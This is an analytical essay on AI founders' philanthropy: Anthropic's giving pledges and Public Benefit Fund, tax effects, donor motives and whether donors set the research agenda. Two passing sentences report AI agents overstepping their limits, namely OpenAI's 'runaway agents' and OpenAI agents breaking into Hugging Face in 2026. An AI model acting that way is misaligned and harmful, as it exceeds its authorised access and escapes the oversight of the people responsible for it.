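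Earlier pledges give some reason to doubt that Anthropic's founders will give away as much as they have promised. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing research group, reviewed the Giving Pledge and found that among the living Americans who signed in 2010, only John and Laura Arnold had kept their promise. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Fortunes in technology shares have often grown faster than their owners gave them away, and Anthropic's founders, who have promised much more, could face the same problem.

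Employees can also fail to follow through, and the company owes its match only when an employee gives. Many of them can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. A gift to a donor-advised fund can't be taken back, but charities may wait years for the money. Anthropic has arrangements with several sponsors of such funds, including Daffy. Daffy's chief executive, Adam Nash, expects these donors to give quickly because they see what AI is already doing. He sells accounts to them, so he isn't neutral, though his reasoning is plausible.

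The Public Benefit Fund is in some ways the least independent of the four. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, it needed shareholders' approval, and it has no minimum yearly payout. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that Anthropic had announced a plan to do something later and had not yet given anything. Anthropic rules out spending the shares on lobbying or political donations, in the United States or abroad. It has promised to publish how it will govern the fund, but had not done so at the announcement.

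Control of the fund therefore depends on control of Anthropic. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, a summary of the document Anthropic filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission in October 2026, reports that the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes through one special share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its public mission, elects most of the directors. The $112 billion implies that the founders own about a tenth of the company, so most of their votes come from the special share rather than their ordinary stock. Unless the filing requires them to keep a minimum holding, they could honour the pledge by giving away 80% of their equity and still keep their majority.

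The Wall Street Journal complained before the filing that the trust had enormous influence over the company under unpublished documents. A stock market listing helps somewhat, because Anthropic must now publish audited accounts, and its directors and senior officers must report their own gifts of stock. But no general rule requires the company to publish a list of the fund's grants. The OpenAI Foundation must list its American grantees and the amounts in an annual tax return, so outsiders will find its giving easier to check than that of Anthropic's fund.

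### Reasons the founders give

In 2010, more than a decade before he helped to found Anthropic, Dario Amodei wrote a guest post for GiveWell about how to choose a charity, explaining where he had given his money for 2009. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls a car journey with Amodei when they were doctoral students, in which they talked about thoroughly investigating which causes could do the most good. Kaplan later joked that they had "so much largesse" to distribute. He told the story in 2025, when he was already rich, but the blog post was written at the time. The post is the best evidence that Amodei's interest in giving did not begin with a need for good publicity. It shows less about the five founders other than Amodei and Kaplan.

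Amodei also gave a political reason in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worried that AI would concentrate wealth so much that it could break society, and argued that the rich have a duty to help prevent this. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, told the Associated Press in May that she expected the company's success to support research on disease and help everyone share in the prosperity. When Anthropic announced the fund, it said "bolder approaches may be needed" to deal with AI's effects on the labour market, but did not specify any. It also said the fund might explore payments to particular groups of people. None of these statements gives preventing extinction as the main purpose of the money.

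Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, is responsible for resilience at the OpenAI Foundation. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, he argued that no general-purpose technology has ever become safe on its own and that many institutions have to share the work of making it safe. He is right about earlier technologies such as electricity, which became safer through wiring codes and inspectors as well as better products. The argument also suits an AI company, since it moves part of the responsibility for a dangerous product from the manufacturer to society.

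### The White House's attack

The Trump White House has attacked effective altruism, to which several of Anthropic's founders and employees have close ties. According to Olson, the White House has emphasised the movement's concern for animals and its comparisons between the value of an infant's life and an adult's, or between people alive now and people who don't exist yet. After Anthropic announced its fund, Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a line from Amodei's 2010 post in which he called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's, and Budowich called this and similar views insane.

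Anyone who spends a limited health budget has to make a comparison like this one, even if it sounds cold. A clinic that treats tuberculosis mostly saves adults, while a vaccination programme mostly saves small children, and a donor who can fund only one is choosing between them whether or not he writes down a number. The first global study of the burden of disease, in the 1990s, also gave a year of a young adult's life more weight than a year of an infant's. Many people would choose different weights from Amodei's, and critics can fairly ask whether a company's founders should apply theirs to $112 billion. But Budowich's quotation shows that Amodei had thought about these questions when he had no company to promote, not that the giving is insincere.

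The attack also has a political context, because Anthropic has supported rules for AI developers that the administration opposes. In November Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that at least one Anthropic founder would soon give to Trump Accounts, the administration's savings programme for children. A founder might like the programme itself, but a company in conflict with a government also has an obvious reason to support that government's favourite charitable project.

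### How much tax the gifts save

Robert B. Reich, the former US labour secretary, argued in 2013 that much of what wealthy Americans deduct as charity goes to opera houses, museums and their own old schools, and that the public pays part of the cost through lost taxes. The Institute for Policy Studies has put that cost at up to 74 cents for each dollar a billionaire gives, counting income, capital gains and estate taxes. Reich's complaint about opera houses hardly fits malaria nets or AI safety, but his larger point still applies, because when a rich person gives untaxed shares, the public loses revenue and the donor decides how the money is used.

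The government loses a lot of revenue from such a gift, but the tax saving doesn't make the gift profitable for the donor. Suppose a founder has $20 billion in shares that cost him almost nothing. If he sells them all, he pays about $4.8 billion in tax at the top federal rate of 23.8% on gains and keeps $15.2 billion. If he gives $16 billion directly to public charities and sells the rest, he owes tax only on the $4 billion he sells. He can also deduct gifts of shares up to 30% of his income, in this case $1.2 billion, which saves him about $240 million. He keeps roughly $3.3 billion.

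The founder is therefore about $12 billion poorer and the charities are $16 billion richer. The Treasury has lost about $4 billion, so the public has in effect paid a quarter of the gift, not counting state and estate taxes. Someone who only wanted to pay less tax could keep the shares, borrow against them and leave them to his children, who under current law would owe no income tax on the earlier gains. Tax relief can explain why donors give shares instead of cash, but not why anyone would give away 80%.

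Tax deductions explain even less about the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic gets no deduction until shares move from the fund to a public charity, and a company can generally deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income. Anthropic's operating income was $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, the first profitable quarter of the six in its filing. If its taxable income were similar, it could deduct about $100 million a quarter, or about 0.14% of the $71 billion fund.

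### Public goodwill

Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before its filing for the listing became public. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, accused it of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". Phil Buchanan, who runs the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but said he would wait for evidence before getting excited. He also warned the company against the arrogance of earlier technology donors who thought that business success had taught them how to give.

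A more ordinary explanation for the date is that a company planning to devote 5% of its shares to charity is legally required to tell investors before they buy. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, said potential investors learned from the announcement what they would be buying. If Anthropic creates new shares for the fund, someone who owned 1% of the company will own 0.95% afterwards, so every shareholder contributes. The disclosure requirement explains why Anthropic announced the fund in October, but not why it created the fund shortly before the listing rather than several years earlier or later.

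The employee match is better evidence against the goodwill theory, because Anthropic offered its most generous terms to early hires, when few people had heard of the company. Recruitment is a stronger rival explanation. Someone who wants to give away a fortune will value a job where the employer adds three shares to each one given. In Anthropic's early years, the people most likely to want this were effective altruists worried about AI, whom the company particularly wanted to hire. The promise also cost Anthropic little, because its shares were then worth little.

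OpenAI has more reason to seek goodwill through its charity. The foundation increased its giving after years of accusations that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. A temporary board of advisers that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta had also urged OpenAI to put far more resources into the charity. Mittendorf warns that attention to the money can obscure the more basic issue of whether the product serves humanity as the founders intended. A foundation could give billions of dollars to excellent projects while the company it controls releases a dangerous model.

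Both companies also have an interest in how governments respond to job losses. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would hold stakes in AI companies and distribute the returns to the public, and Altman has talked to members of both parties about sharing equity. Reich's argument is more serious here than in the case of the founders' taxes. If AI makes many workers poorer, a legislature can tax the winners and answer to voters for how it spends the money, while a company with its own fund decides for itself which workers deserve help. Voluntary payments might reduce the pressure for a tax, but they might also help people years before a divided Congress acted.

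### Forecasts of a flood

Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the value of the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 1% of that went to AI risk research, the field would receive $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient Giving spent on technical AI safety in 2025. Her estimate converts share values and promises into a yearly flow, so it shows what donors could give if they kept their promises.

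Some organisations are already acting on forecasts like this. In July Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". If new donors will soon pay for malaria nets, money spent now does more good than money saved for later. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months looking for obstacles to rapid growth. Recipients need mobile phones, so it is building a supply chain to provide them for about $15 each. Coefficient Giving and GiveDirectly will have moved too early if share prices collapse before the donors sell.

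Alexander Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot but that he didn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, warns that spending charitable money well is hard. This may be especially hard in AI risk research. The field has few experienced people and the AI companies hire many of them, so a sudden increase in grants could raise salaries faster than it produces research.

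Soskis sees some reason to expect these donors to act faster than earlier ones. He says people made rich by AI combine a sense of "extreme peril" with a belief in enormous promise, so they have less reason to build a foundation that will last for centuries. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within ten years gains little by saving money for the 2060s. If the donors act on these beliefs, they would differ in this respect from Rockefeller and Carnegie.

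### When scrutiny depends on share prices

TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggest that much of Anthropic's money will go to effective altruist organisations and AI safety research. Some of these groups test Anthropic's models, propose rules for the company or publish criticism of it. Even Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI's runaway agents in 2026, relies mainly on a funder with family ties to Anthropic.

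If a testing organisation depended on a donor who gave it a fixed number of Anthropic shares each year, its budget would roughly halve if the share price fell from $83 to $40. An ordinary recession could cause such a fall, but so could a serious accident with one of the company's models, and the organisation would then lose the money just when the public most needed its testing. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that its growth may not last and that AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity, so neither event is far-fetched.

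The testing organisation would also know that its work could lower the price. A report that delayed an important model, or a successful campaign for strict rules, might cost its donors billions of dollars and the organisation part of next year's budget. Its director could decide to study a different problem without anyone making a threat.

Some effective altruists see an advantage in holding AI shares, an idea they call mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the dangers grow and the shares rise, so a donor who owns them will have the most money when safety work is most urgent. If progress stalls, the donor loses money, but safety work is also less urgent. This works well when share prices follow the speed of progress, but fails when an accident or scandal makes AI look more dangerous and the companies less valuable.

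Charities can escape much of this dependence by selling donated shares at once, as many do, and keeping the money in ordinary investments. A grant that pays five years of salaries in advance is worth the same whatever happens to Anthropic. The dependence is harder to escape for shares that donors have not yet given, and for the two large pools that the companies created. Anthropic says it doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, so the Public Benefit Fund can raise money from its shares only by selling them or borrowing against them. The OpenAI Foundation will have a similar choice after OpenAI lists. Both could sell gradually and spread the money across other investments, though large sales might depress the price and alarm other shareholders.

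Researchers may come to need more than money from these companies, because most work on dangerous AI requires access to the newest models and expensive computing time. The OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* lists a job that involves managing the relationship with OpenAI and securing model access for grantees. That access could be very useful to a university group that can't afford to run thousands of tests. But an endowment in ordinary shares would not protect the group if OpenAI withdrew access after a critical report, and a cash grant from someone else could not buy access to a model OpenAI had not released.

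## Which motives fit the record

Commentators often describe these donors as a single group of technology billionaires with the same taste in causes. The table shows the main individual donors and their best-known gifts. A dash means no known major gift.

| Donor | SETI | Asteroid detection | AI risk research |
|---|---|---|---|
| William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore | About $1 million each at first, then yearly support | – | – |
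| Paul Allen | About $1 million at first, later the Allen array | – | – |
| Franklin Antonio | $200 million bequest | – | – |
| Yuri Milner | $100 million commitment | – | – |
| Charles Simonyi | – | $20 million for the Rubin telescope | – |
| Bill Gates | – | $10 million for the Rubin telescope | – |
| Peter Thiel | – | – | $1.6 million to MIRI, and a gift to OpenAI |
| Jaan Tallinn | – | – | Most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $146 million |
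| Elon Musk | – | – | $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, about $40 million to OpenAI |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | – | – | $30 million to OpenAI, and most of Coefficient Giving's AI grants |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | – | – | About $20 million through the Future Fund |
| Vitalik Buterin | – | – | Tokens worth $665 million on paper |

None of these 14 donors, counting Moskovitz and Tuna as one, is known to have backed more than one of the three causes. The table leaves out Anthropic's founders, who have not named their recipients, and B612's supporters, whose individual gifts are mostly unknown.

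Timing partly explains the split. Packard died in 1996, four years before Eliezer Yudkowsky founded his institute, so he had no AI risk charity to give to, but Allen, Antonio, Milner and Gates all could have given to one. The SETI money came largely from people who made electronic hardware, though Allen made his fortune in software and Milner is an internet investor. The AI money came largely from people who first got rich on the internet or cryptocurrency.

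Inside Philanthropy found similar variety among large donors generally in 2017. Over two dozen members of the Giving Pledge came from finance, and many of the older donors still gave to the universities they had attended. A good explanation has to predict who funded what, and a taste shared by all rich technologists can't explain why one paid for a radio telescope and another for AI research.

### Doing the most good

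Tuna says that she and Moskovitz try to do as much good as possible with each dollar, and Bankman-Fried said much the same. Donors with this aim would support causes unrelated to one another, pass over a problem once others had done the cheap work, and ignore their own tastes.

The idea that donors choose causes by comparing the alternatives fits Moskovitz and Tuna's record well. They have given far more for malaria than for OpenAI, and their staff reviewed asteroid detection in 2013 without making it a priority. The idea fits Tallinn less well, since he found his causes through people he met. It does not fit the SETI donors at all, because none of them is known to have compared SETI with other uses of the money.

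The same reasoning can also lead donors away from charity. In May 2026 Semafor reported that Jeff Bezos had told CNBC that his companies would do much more good for society than his gifts, and that Musk quickly agreed. Bezos was comparing benefits, as Tuna does, but his conclusion let him keep his money in his business. When most of the numbers are guesses, a donor can justify almost any choice this way. A comparison is therefore better evidence of motive if the donor wrote it down before deciding. Open Philanthropy did this for asteroids, but it published no such comparison before deciding to fund OpenAI.

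### Curiosity and science fiction

Drezner thinks bad science fiction shapes these donors' fears. He writes that a superintelligent machine has no parallel in history, so people who think about it draw on the "synthetic experiences" of popular culture. The novelist Charles Stross complained in 2023 that technology billionaires were trying to build the science fiction they grew up on.

If science fiction were the main reason, the same people should have funded all three causes, since aliens, asteroid impacts and rebellious machines are all standard plots. B612 could not pay for its telescope even though Hollywood had released two films about impacts from space in 1998, *Armageddon* and *Deep Impact*.

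Curiosity best explains the SETI gifts. Milner had wanted to be a physicist, Antonio worked on the equipment, and Hewlett and Packard gave for years without a result. Where it is known how donors became interested in AI risk, it was usually through non-fiction. Tallinn read Yudkowsky's essays and Musk read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Novels may have made them more receptive, but they could have had the same effect on almost anyone in the industry, including the many people who never gave.

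Taste in fiction is also a poor guide to what someone will do. Musk named two of SpaceX's landing ships after spacecraft in Iain M. Banks's novels about a society without money, but he runs companies for profit.

### Fear for oneself

Some technology billionaires have prepared for disaster privately. *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, by Harrison Dupré, collects the best-known examples. Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and land in Big Sur that he could fly to. Thiel has property in New Zealand and a New Zealand passport. Mark Zuckerberg has built an underground space of about 5,000 square feet in Hawaii, which he calls a "little shelter". Ilya Sutskever reportedly told colleagues at OpenAI that they would build a bunker before releasing an AI with general human abilities.

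Drezner adds that many of these men probably expect technology to extend their lives far beyond the normal span, as Tallinn reportedly does.

B612 did not raise its $450 million for Sentinel, even after the explosion over Chelyabinsk, which suggests that dread of catastrophe alone does not make people give. Fear for oneself could still explain why donors chose AI over asteroids. Asteroids kill about 100 people a year on average, out of eight billion, so the risk to any one person over 40 years is about one in two million, and someone who worked this out would have ignored Sentinel. A donor who accepts the 5% chance of catastrophe that AI researchers gave would see AI as about 100,000 times more dangerous to him.

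Self-preservation does not explain the size of their gifts. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate, $1 billion of AI safety spending cuts the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. A donor who gave only to save himself would be valuing his own life at $100 trillion, roughly what the whole world economy produces in a year. If the danger is 5% instead of the 0.1% they assumed, that figure falls to $2 trillion, which is still more than any of these donors owns. Doctors and bodyguards would protect a selfish donor much better for the same money, so he would need to believe that his gift works thousands of times better than this estimate suggests.

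The people with shelters and the donors are also mostly different people. Zuckerberg does not appear in the table, and Thiel has turned against the cause. Altman's stores would be more useful in a pandemic or a nuclear accident than against a hostile AI. They also include potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

### Standing among peers

Andrew Carnegie called it a disgrace to die rich, and giving has earned rich people respect ever since. Philip Lubin's complaint about Breakthrough and the FTX estate's claims about Bankman-Fried's foundation both point to a desire for that respect.

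Donors who wanted admiration would make large, public promises and might be slower to pay. Starshot and OpenAI both fit this pattern, since each received only a fraction of the sum announced. However, Musk may have wanted OpenAI to announce the bigger figure to impress the researchers it hoped to hire.

The early gifts are harder to explain this way. SETI embarrassed politicians in 1993, and few people had heard of Yudkowsky's institute when Tallinn gave it $5,000. Preventing disasters also brings little glory. Drezner notes that officials can rarely claim credit for a crisis that never happened, because voters seldom think about what might have been. A donor who helps prevent a disaster has the same problem.

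A donor may care more about what a few friends think than about public opinion. In Jaan Tallinn's circle, a gift for AI safety would earn more respect than a gift to an opera house. The wish for that respect is hard to distinguish from sincere conviction, because donors hear the arguments for AI safety from the same friends whose approval they may want.

The FTX collapse provides a partial test of whether donors give mainly for approval. It badly damaged the reputation of effective altruism, so donors with that motive should have backed away. Moskovitz and Tuna's organisation paused most new commitments on long-term risks for a time, but by 2025 it was spending more on AI safety than ever. Musk's and Bezos's recent remarks that business does more good than charity should also make it easier for other billionaires not to give, yet Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their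 shares.

### Commercial advantage

At least five of the six AI donors in the table have also held shares in leading AI companies, directly or through their own firms. Thiel, Tallinn and Musk invested in DeepMind, and Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried's companies invested in Anthropic. Only Buterin has no known stake. Financial interest fits the table more closely than any other motive, and critics are understandably suspicious of the overlap.

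However, Tallinn and Moskovitz both gave to AI safety before they bought these shares. People in Yudkowsky's circle met the founders of AI companies early, as Thiel did, so they could buy shares that others did not know about.

A purely commercial donor would also not have chosen recipients such as MIRI, which Tallinn funded. Business interest does not explain the SETI gifts, since SETI has no commercial market, and only weakly explains Buterin's. It explains Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI much better than his 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute.

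A donor can also start out worried and acquire a financial interest later. The early gifts are weak evidence of what Tallinn or Moskovitz would do today if one of their grantees proposed a rule that would halve Anthropic's value.

### Ideology

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres trace the pursuit of general AI, and the fear of it, to a group of movements they call TESCREAL. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four look forward to technology that will remake human bodies and minds, machines far cleverer than people, or a civilisation spread through space. Rationalism here means the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays.

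In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal (2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's argument that transhumanism began with twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Gebru and Torres argue that its successors kept the old preoccupation with IQ and added a nearly religious expectation of paradise or doom, and that these beliefs encouraged rich people to pay for a machine that could do anything. They consider the project unsafe from the start because nobody can write a full set of tests for a machine with no defined job. In the abstract on *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, they say the movement uses the language of safety "to evade accountability" for systems that harm marginalised people and centralise power.

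Critics have some evidence about the thinkers. Torres found a 1996 email in which Bostrom, then a 23-year-old student, used a racial slur and wrote that white people were more intelligent than black people. He apologised in 2023, though critics said he never withdrew the claim about intelligence. In a 2002 paper on existential risk, he discussed "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people might have more children. Tallinn, Musk and Open Philanthropy helped fund work at his Oxford institute.

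Jaiswal lists eight current and former billionaires whom Gebru and Torres connect with these ideas: Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Buterin, Bankman-Fried and the investor Marc Andreessen. The list includes every AI donor in the table but no donor to SETI or asteroid detection. Jaiswal also reports that the eight have contributed "tens of billions of dollars". Their known gifts for AI risk research are a small fraction of that, so most of the money must be something else, probably business investment.

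Critics reply that these people do not share one ideology. In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the term can help outsiders follow Silicon Valley's arguments, but says that Torres treats anyone who accepts one idea as accepting them all, when an effective altruist can worry about AI without wanting to remake the human body. Asterisk has ties to effective altruism, so it is defending its own side. Wood, a transhumanist who rejects longtermism, makes a similar objection in *Against Contractionism*. Oliver Habryka, who helped to design Tallinn's grantmaking system, says that he has never met a cosmist.

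The donors' actions support the critics on this point. Tallinn signed a call to pause AI development, while Andreessen has compared slowing it down to murder. Thiel has denounced Yudkowsky. Gebru and Torres answer that hope for superintelligence and fear of it are two sides of the same belief, and Torres has called the two camps' visions of the future "more or less identical". Both camps may agree that AI will decide humanity's future, but one funds efforts to slow it down that the other opposes. TESCREAL is therefore more useful for tracing where donors got their ideas than for predicting what they will fund, and it doesn't explain hundreds of millions of dollars for malaria charities.

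The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a more psychological explanation in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. Musk had described an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the whole planet in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that a machine pursuing one goal at any cost behaves like a Silicon Valley company pursuing growth. He thought the founders' fear was probably sincere, but that they expected a machine to act without restraint because they had built their own companies that way.

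Projection is a more appealing description of Musk, who tried to gain control of OpenAI, than of the donors as a group. If it explained the giving, the founders of the most aggressive companies should be the most worried, but Zuckerberg and Bezos are not among the main donors. The argument about AI risk also did not begin with founders. Yudkowsky had never run a large company, Bostrom is a philosopher, and the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about machines that improve themselves in 1965. Chiang's comparison can even support the donors' fears, because companies cause great harm when they chase a single number, even though they are made of people who can refuse an order.

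Luke Kemp, who has studied existential risk at Cambridge, criticises the preference for technical fixes. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), he and Carla Zoe Cremer argued that the field's most influential approach relies on moral views that most people do not hold, and they called for more democratic decisions about extreme risks. Technical fixes would suit a rich donor because they leave wealth and power where they are. Much of the money for AI risk does go to technical research, and Buterin prefers secure hardware to new laws.

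Sentinel is a difficult case for this explanation because technology donors did not fund it, although it was an almost purely technical fix that needed no treaty or new law and threatened nobody's business. Donors have also increasingly funded political work on AI, including the Future of Life Institute's campaign for regulation. A defender of Kemp could answer that even this political work concerns a technology and rarely affects its owners' wealth. An effective altruist would reply that inequality and climate change are less neglected than AI safety.

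In his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, the astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker argues that technology billionaires reduce every problem to a technical one and believe that growth can continue for ever, among the stars if necessary. In his view, this belief turns the growth of their companies into a moral duty. He also disputes Musk's case for a city on Mars as insurance for humanity, pointing out that Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

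Becker's account fits Musk well and Milner's Starshot fairly well. It fits donors who pay people to slow AI down less well. He also criticises a broader set of ideas than the case for funding safety research. Someone can think cities on Mars are a fantasy and still fear an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can control.

### Studies of the technology elite

Researchers have found it hard to interview such people about their views. Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), in *A class for itself?*, started with the 100 richest people in technology on a Forbes list from August 2017. They asked all 100 for an interview, and one agreed, according to Research Career's *Tech elite views reviewed*. They instead analysed 49,790 tweets from the 30 with verified English-language accounts, 17 letters to the Giving Pledge, and the mission statements of 60 foundations. They compared the tweets with the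 same number from random American users, and the letters with those of other wealthy signatories.

Brockmann and colleagues used software that counted words from set lists, ignoring grammar and context. It found words connected with merit in 4,633 of the technology elite's tweets and 2,267 of the public's. The elite also used about twice as many words about achievement. In their pledge letters, they used religious terms half as often as other rich signers, though both groups often promised to make the world a better place. The researchers concluded that the technology elite is a distinct class that sees success as a reward for merit and sincerely believes in its missions. They rejected the journalist Anand Giridharadas's harsher view that elite donors want to improve the world only as long as their own privileges are safe.

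The finding about merit is weaker than it looks because the list of merit words included "great", "value" and "important", and "great" was one of the elite's two most common words. An executive who praised his great team would have counted as invoking merit. The study also compared the elite's tweets with those of ordinary Americans, who seldom have a company to promote. Executives from other industries would have been a fairer comparison. Word counts cannot establish whether a stated mission is sincere. According to Inverse, Brockmann and Torpey acknowledged that public relations staff might manage the tweets and letters.

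The foundations' mission statements are more useful for these cases. Their most common words were "foundation", "education" and "research". Extinction, space and aliens were not among the leading words, so a typical technology billionaire probably funds schools. The people who paid for SETI or AI safety were unusual even among their peers, and a theory about technology billionaires as a class will not explain them. Brockmann and colleagues also found that the most common word differed by generation. It was "research" for the oldest group, who made hardware, "school" for the software group and "can" for the internet group. The groups were small, but the hardware founders' interest in research matches the early SETI gifts. The sample misses some important donors, including Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX two years after Forbes made its list.

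The sociologist Paul Schervish interviewed high-tech donors in early 2001. In *Hyperagency and High-Tech Donors* (2003), he argued that the very rich differ from other people mainly in what they can expect to achieve alone. Most people look for the best place in a world that others have arranged, but the very rich can rearrange part of it, an ability he called hyperagency. An ordinary donor supports a charity, while a hyperagent can create one or change what an existing one does.

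One of Schervish's examples is a former Hewlett-Packard executive who helped raise $13 million in about three months to save 25,000 acres of forest and its lynx. He told other donors that they would have something like a finished product within a year or two, and they agreed at once. These people had spent their careers in groups of 20 to 40 that could bring a new product to market in two years, and they saw no reason why charity should be slower. Many of his interviewees also deliberately looked for neglected problems. They did so years before effective altruists made neglectedness a formal test, so the habit may come partly from business, where investors look for markets that others have missed.

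Hyperagency describes Tallinn, Musk and Milner well, since all three helped to start new organisations or programmes. It may also help to explain Sentinel's failure. B612's founders had already chosen the telescope and the builder, so a donor could only pay for part of someone else's plan. But Hewlett and Packard funded SETI on those terms, at a much lower price. Schervish did not treat hyperagency as a complete motive. He thought rich people were no more selfish or generous than anyone else and gave for the usual mixture of reasons, including prestige, guilt and gratitude. He also found that heirs and owners of older businesses gave in similar ways. The idea is therefore better at explaining why a rich donor expects to succeed than why he picks a particular cause.

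### What motives can and cannot settle

One gift can fit several motives, and it separates them only if people with different motives would have acted differently. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that an investor in an AI company gives mainly out of worry or mainly for business reasons. If both kinds of investor would fund a laboratory that tests AI models, then a grant to such a laboratory tells the reader nothing. Now suppose that 60% of the worried investors, but only 20% of the commercial ones, would sign a public call to pause their own company's work. After a signature, the odds in favour of worry are:

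$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.6}{0.2} = 3$$

The updated probability that worry is the main reason is 75%. The percentages are invented, but the method shows why Tallinn's support for a pause is stronger evidence of his motives than his grants to testing groups. Musk's signature is weaker evidence, since he had a rival company to build. The calculation also assumes that each donor has one main reason, though most people have several.

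A donor's motives do not show whether the danger is real. Weapons scientists who needed new work promoted asteroid defence in the early 1990s, but the danger they described was real, and an asteroid blew out windows in Chelyabinsk in 2013. Likewise, a donor's sincere fear of AI may be mistaken, and research funded for cynical reasons may turn out to be right. Motive matters more when a claim rests on the judgement of people the donor pays, because outsiders then have reason to look for independent evidence. They can check claims about asteroids against the orbits, and claims about AI against what the systems do, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026.

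## Whether the giving sets the agenda for research and policy

Critics of AI philanthropy often object more to its agenda-setting than to donors' motives. Agenda-setting is influence over which problems researchers, officials and the public treat as important. The critics make three separate claims about it, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

| Claim | What would show it | What else could explain the evidence |
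|---|---|---|
| Donors decide which problems get researchers | Researchers change subject when money arrives or stops, or drop work that a funder would dislike | The researchers already cared about the subject, and donors found them |
| Donors staff government with people who share their concerns | Offices with donor-paid staff change their bills more than similar offices do | Offices already interested in the subject ask for the staff |
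| Donors change what the public worries about | People who see donor-funded messages worry more about one danger, or less about others | Events and people's own experience of AI would have worried them anyway |

Donors could set the agenda for SETI because a few of them paid for almost all the American research after 1993. Their influence on AI is harder to measure because companies, governments and other foundations also fund work on it.

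### Who decides what researchers study

AI safety would be a much smaller field without its donors. In a 2024 study, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues examined how the field grew, looking at its online forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers that forum members have posted. By then, one community has supplied the student's reading, career advice and idea of good research.

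Ahmed and colleagues call the AI safety community an epistemic community, meaning a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* says the community's culture drives much of today's research and policymaking. Donors paid for much of the community's work, including through the FTX Future Fund, but the community outlived that fund.

The study explains how ideas and people spread, but it can't show what the same researchers would have done without the money. Writers also influenced donors, since Tallinn and Musk took up the cause after reading Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The donors' money then let many more people work on problems the two writers had defined.

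AI safety research also grew up partly outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers avoided some of academia's faults this way but may have lost some of its strengths. An analysis of more than 6,000 papers found only fragile links between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies present harms such as biased software. Separate funders may have widened that gap, but researchers in the two fields also disagree about what matters and would probably have formed separate groups anyway.

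Donors probably have less control over research now than they did in 2020. By one count, governments overtook philanthropists as funders of AI safety around 2023, when Britain and other countries began setting up national institutes.

### A paper that reviewers wanted to stop

If a few donors pay for a whole field, researchers may avoid criticising the donors' ideas. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp say they ran into this problem with their 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*, which criticised the field's leading approach to existential risk as "techno-utopian". In a forum post of the same name, Cremer wrote that they had produced 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, about half of them chosen as likely sceptics. She wrote that some reviewers, often senior scholars, warned them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could lose them funding from organisations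 such as Open Philanthropy. According to Cremer, some also tried to prevent publication, and she and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper.

She also wrote that she did not know whether the fears about funding were justified. Several funders replied that they were unfounded. William MacAskill apologised for what the authors had been through and offered to pay for similar criticism. Someone commenting on behalf of Open Philanthropy said that whoever had issued the warnings did not speak for it, and the head of EA Funds said he was interested in paying for critiques.

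These replies are reassuring about what funders would do openly, but the reviewers' fear could still have done harm. A scholar who expects to lose a grant may stay silent even if no funder would have taken it away. Cremer, however, gave no example of anyone losing a grant. One commenter asked what "tried to prevent" meant in practice and thought the paper had met resistance because it asserted too much and argued too little.

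The commenters also disagreed about whether a funder should prefer people who share its views. One argued that an animal rights charity may favour applicants who care about animals. Another replied that research is different, because a funder who keeps checking whether researchers still agree with it ends up paying for its own conclusions. For research, the second argument is stronger, because the funder is supposed to want an answer it does not already have. It applies less to campaigns, which exist to promote a view.

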